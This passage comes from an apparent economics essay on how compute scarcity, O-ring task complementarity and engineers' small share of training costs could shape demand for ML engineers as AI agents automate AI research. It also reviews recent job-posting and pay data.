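With *σ* = 0.5, the effort never reaches 2, however much labour the company adds.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure labour by adding the number of AI workers to the number of human ones, treating the two as interchangeable. A low *σ* therefore means that compute limits research, but it doesn't determine whether people or AI do the work.

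Scarce computing power may even be bad for engineers. When labour grows tenfold in this example, the contribution of one more worker falls to 66% of its earlier level if *σ* = 2, but to 3% if *σ* = 0.5. If agents supply the extra labour and can do everything engineers do, engineers' work loses the most value when compute limits progress the most.

### Opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as pay rose relative to the price of compute. In their basic version, *σ* was 2.58, so compute and labour were strong substitutes. When they instead counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable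 from zero. If *σ* were zero, extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

The results differ because compute got cheaper while the largest models grew. Suppose pay doubles, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a frontier model needs 100 times as much compute. Relative to pay, raw compute then costs a twentieth of what it did, and a company that uses far more of it per worker seems to be replacing labour with compute. But a frontier-sized experiment costs ten times as much as before, or five times as much relative to pay. If the company still runs as many of these experiments per worker, labour doesn't seem able to replace them.

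Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The second version therefore assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company had enough compute to run never changed, and they warn that it could be "badly wrong" for this reason. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first version's estimate fell to 0.89, which implies that compute and research labour are complements rather than substitutes. They also assumed that AI did none of the research labour before 2025.

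In their September 2026 review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They think better software alone could not set off an explosive acceleration of AI progress if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. But engineers can already extrapolate from very small models, and more research could improve the extrapolation. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This would be an inexpensive way to learn more about *σ*, but it would provide little evidence about jobs unless the managers also said whether the extra researchers had to be human.

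### When agents compete for the same chips

Scarce compute could also protect engineers by raising the price of agents, which run on chips too. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which people can stay employed even if AI is more productive at every task, because companies weigh productivity against price. If an agent does twice as much work an hour as an engineer but costs three times as much an hour, a company pays less for the same work by employing the engineer.

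At current prices, engineers would have trouble competing with agents on cost. An ML engineer earning $260,000 a year, the median salary in 2024 job advertisements on Indeed, costs $1,000 per weekday before benefits. At October's price, that pays for 365 chip-hours, or about 15 H100s running for a full day. The engineer is cheaper only if an agent needs more chip time than that to do the same day's work equally well.

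Agents probably need far less computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an agent uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher a working day. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. Even 1% of that capacity would be equivalent to at least 20,000 researchers. This calculation applies only if agents reach expert level without using more computing power per task than they do today, and they have not yet reached that level across the whole job. Still, the obstacle to replacing engineers seems to be what agents can do rather than a shortage of chips to run them.

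### The steps that people keep

Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow AI research even with a huge AI workforce: good ideas become harder to find, compute and data are limited, some tasks resist automation, and some processes are slow, such as training runs of three months or more. Of these, only the tasks that resist automation necessarily leave work for people.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the share of research tasks that only people can do. Each 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks this share by *μ*%. If *μ* were 0.5, for example, a fourfold improvement would halve the share. The tasks are complements, so even a small human share could hold back the research, and the people who did those tasks would be valuable.

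The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993 explains how a small share can be worth a lot. Kremer named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe. The steps are not separable, because one bad step can spoil the dish. In a simple version of the model, the expected value of a product that needs *n* steps is

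*V* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *V* is the value of a perfect product and each *q* is the probability that one step goes right.

Suppose a training project worth $10 million has ten steps and people do each one correctly 95% of the time. Its expected value is about $6 million. Improving the last step to 99% would add about $252,000. Now suppose agents take over the first nine steps and do each correctly 99% of the time. The same improvement to the last step, which a person still does, would add about $365,000. The engineer's skill has become 45% more valuable because another step is less likely to ruin the project.

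In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add that workers can spend the time automation saves them on the steps that remain. An engineer who divided a 40-hour week among ten steps could spend all 40 hours on the last one if the other nine were automated. Total labour income can therefore rise when companies automate part of a job. Measures that average the risk of automation across tasks overstate how many people will lose their jobs.

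This helps engineers only while they are better than agents at the remaining step. In the example, the improvement from 95% to 99% is worth $365,000 whether a person or an agent makes it. If an agent later reached 99.5% and the engineer stayed at 99%, the agent would add another $46,000 per project. Reliability therefore matters in the O-ring model in the same way as in the delegation condition. Gans and Goldfarb also find that companies may automate several tasks together even if the machines improve smoothly, so a job could change suddenly.

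Companies may even give agents steps that people do better. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps and show that having AI do a whole chain of them can be cheapest, even if people have the advantage at some. They also find that, in practice, AI is more likely to do a step if it does the neighbouring ones.

Expensive chips can make it less attractive to wait for a person. Suppose an engineer's judgement of a pilot training experiment is worth $100 more than an agent's, but the engineer takes an hour to reply. If 64 chips sit idle in the meantime, the delay costs $175 at October's price, so the company does better to let the agent decide. But if the engineer's judgement could save a $5 million run, the cost of an hour's delay would be trivial.

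Closer dependence between tasks does not always raise pay, either. In the model of *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025), where companies pay workers to make an effort instead of shirking, everyone's wages fall as the tasks become more complementary. This is probably because workers are less tempted to shirk when one person's shirking can make the whole project fail, so the company can motivate them with less money.

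### A small part of the bill

Engineers might also benefit because their pay is a small part of the cost of a training run. In economics, the Hicks-Marshall rules describe when employers' demand for a group of workers changes little with its pay. This tends to happen when other inputs can't easily replace the workers, when customers will still buy the product at a higher price, and when the other inputs are in short supply. A small share of total cost often has the same effect. If engineers account for $10 million of a $490 million run, a 20% pay rise adds only 0.4% to the total.

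If the company can buy as much of the other inputs as it likes at a fixed price, the percentage fall in demand for labour after a 1% pay rise is

(1 − *s*) × *σ* + *s* × *η*

where *s* is labour's share of the cost, *σ* is now the elasticity of substitution between engineers and everything else, and *η* is the percentage fall in sales after a 1% rise in the product's price. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With *s* = 1/3, *σ* = 0.2 and *η* = 1.5 (the last two are illustrative), a 1% pay rise reduces demand for engineers by 0.63%. If their share were only 5%, demand would fall by 0.27%.

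Good agents could reverse this. If they raised *σ* to 5, the same pay rise would reduce demand by 4.8% at a 5% share, compared with 3.8% at a share of one third. A small share protects workers only if employers find it harder to replace them than customers find it to stop buying the product. Otherwise, it makes their position slightly worse.

A small wage bill does limit what a company can gain by replacing its engineers. If agents could do the $10 million of work for $1 million, the company would save $9 million. Replacing the engineers would then be worthwhile under the delegation condition only if it added less than 1.8 percentage points to the risk of ruining the $490 million run.

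### How many engineers a fixed supply of chips needs

The O-ring model can explain why the remaining engineers earn more, but not how many of them a company needs. One person may be able to supervise many agents. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of Anthropic's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

In the first example, 200 engineers prepared 1,000 experiments a month, or five each. If agents did most of the preparation and each engineer could supervise 50 experiments a month, the laboratory would need only 20 engineers for the same 1,000 experiments. With enough chips for 10,000 experiments, it could keep all 200 busy. Scarce compute would therefore eliminate 180 jobs, because the laboratory couldn't expand its research to use the time the agents saved.

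Companies might use some of the spare time to plan experiments more carefully or look for silent errors. Both become more valuable when chips are scarce, because a wasted experiment is harder to replace, but that does not mean companies will need more engineers. Agents can do some of this work too, and there is no obvious reason it would need exactly as many people as before.

### Postings, pay and entry-level hiring

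Companies still advertise for more ML engineers than they did before the pandemic. Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025) reports that US postings for ML engineers were 59% higher in early 2025 than in early 2020, while postings for software engineers were 49% lower. But ML engineer postings had fallen 47% from their peak in early 2022. Postings for "AI/ML engineer", previously a rare title, did even better, so the ML engineer figures may understate demand.

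More recent figures mostly cover related jobs. According to Indeed Hiring Lab's *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* (2026), data and analytics postings fell by 10.1% in the year to January 2026, while software development postings were almost unchanged. Indeed Hiring Lab also found that by mid-2026, software postings were nearly 15% higher than in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, although postings overall had fallen by 7%. Software postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

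Other data suggest a weaker recovery. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which covers more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, reports that engineering openings grew by only 2.5% in the past year, compared with 15% in 2025 and 29% in 2024. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half as many as in 2022.

Pay remains high. The median salary for ML engineers was $205,000 among postings from September and October 2026 that gave a salary, according to *AI jobs post a median $170,500 a year* by MobiusEngine Jobs, a company that sells job-search tools. Indeed's figure for 2024 was $260,000, but the two companies used different postings and methods, so the difference doesn't show that pay has fallen. Data scientists, a related occupation, earned a median of $130,000 in March 2026, and ADP Research, part of a large payroll company,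 found that their pay was growing faster than in the previous two years.

New entrants have done worse. Companies have asked for more experience in technology postings since 2023, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience Requirements Have Tightened Amid the Tech Hiring Freeze* (2025). Senior roles accounted for 71% of the rise in US software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. In a Stanford analysis of payroll records reported by the trade publication R&D World, employment fell by 20% among software developers aged 22 to 25 between late 2022 and September 2025, but grew by 6% to 9% among those over 30.

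The pattern may be similar for ML engineers. 365 Data Science, which sells training courses, examined 1,157 postings for its *Machine Learning Engineer Job Outlook 2026* and found that most employers wanted two to six years' experience and that entry-level jobs were far rarer. Without comparable figures for earlier years, it is impossible to tell whether AI has made them rarer. If companies stop training beginners, they could eventually run short of people who can supervise agents on large runs.

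Official US statistics do not count ML engineers as a separate occupation. For the closest occupations, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) projects that between 2024 and 2034 employment will grow by 33.5% for data scientists, 19.7% for computer and information research scientists and 15.8% for software developers. It expects the adoption of AI to contribute to this growth. These projections could be wrong if agents improve much faster.

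None of these trends has a clear cause. Almost half of the fall in technology postings between the 2022 peak and July 2025 happened before ChatGPT came out. Interest rates were also rising, and companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Since late 2023, technology postings have moved roughly in line with postings for jobs that AI affects little, such as nursing and construction. AI could still have prevented a recovery. The rebound after February 2025 is just as hard to explain, because it coincided with both better coding agents and a boom in AI investment.

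That boom makes ML engineers especially hard to study. Companies may need fewer engineers per project but still hire more because they have started so many projects. Employers also rarely specify in job advertisements whether an engineer will tune models on eight chips or launch a run on 100,000. To find out whether costly failures protect jobs, researchers would need to compare hiring for these two kinds of work as agents improve, but no public data set separates them.
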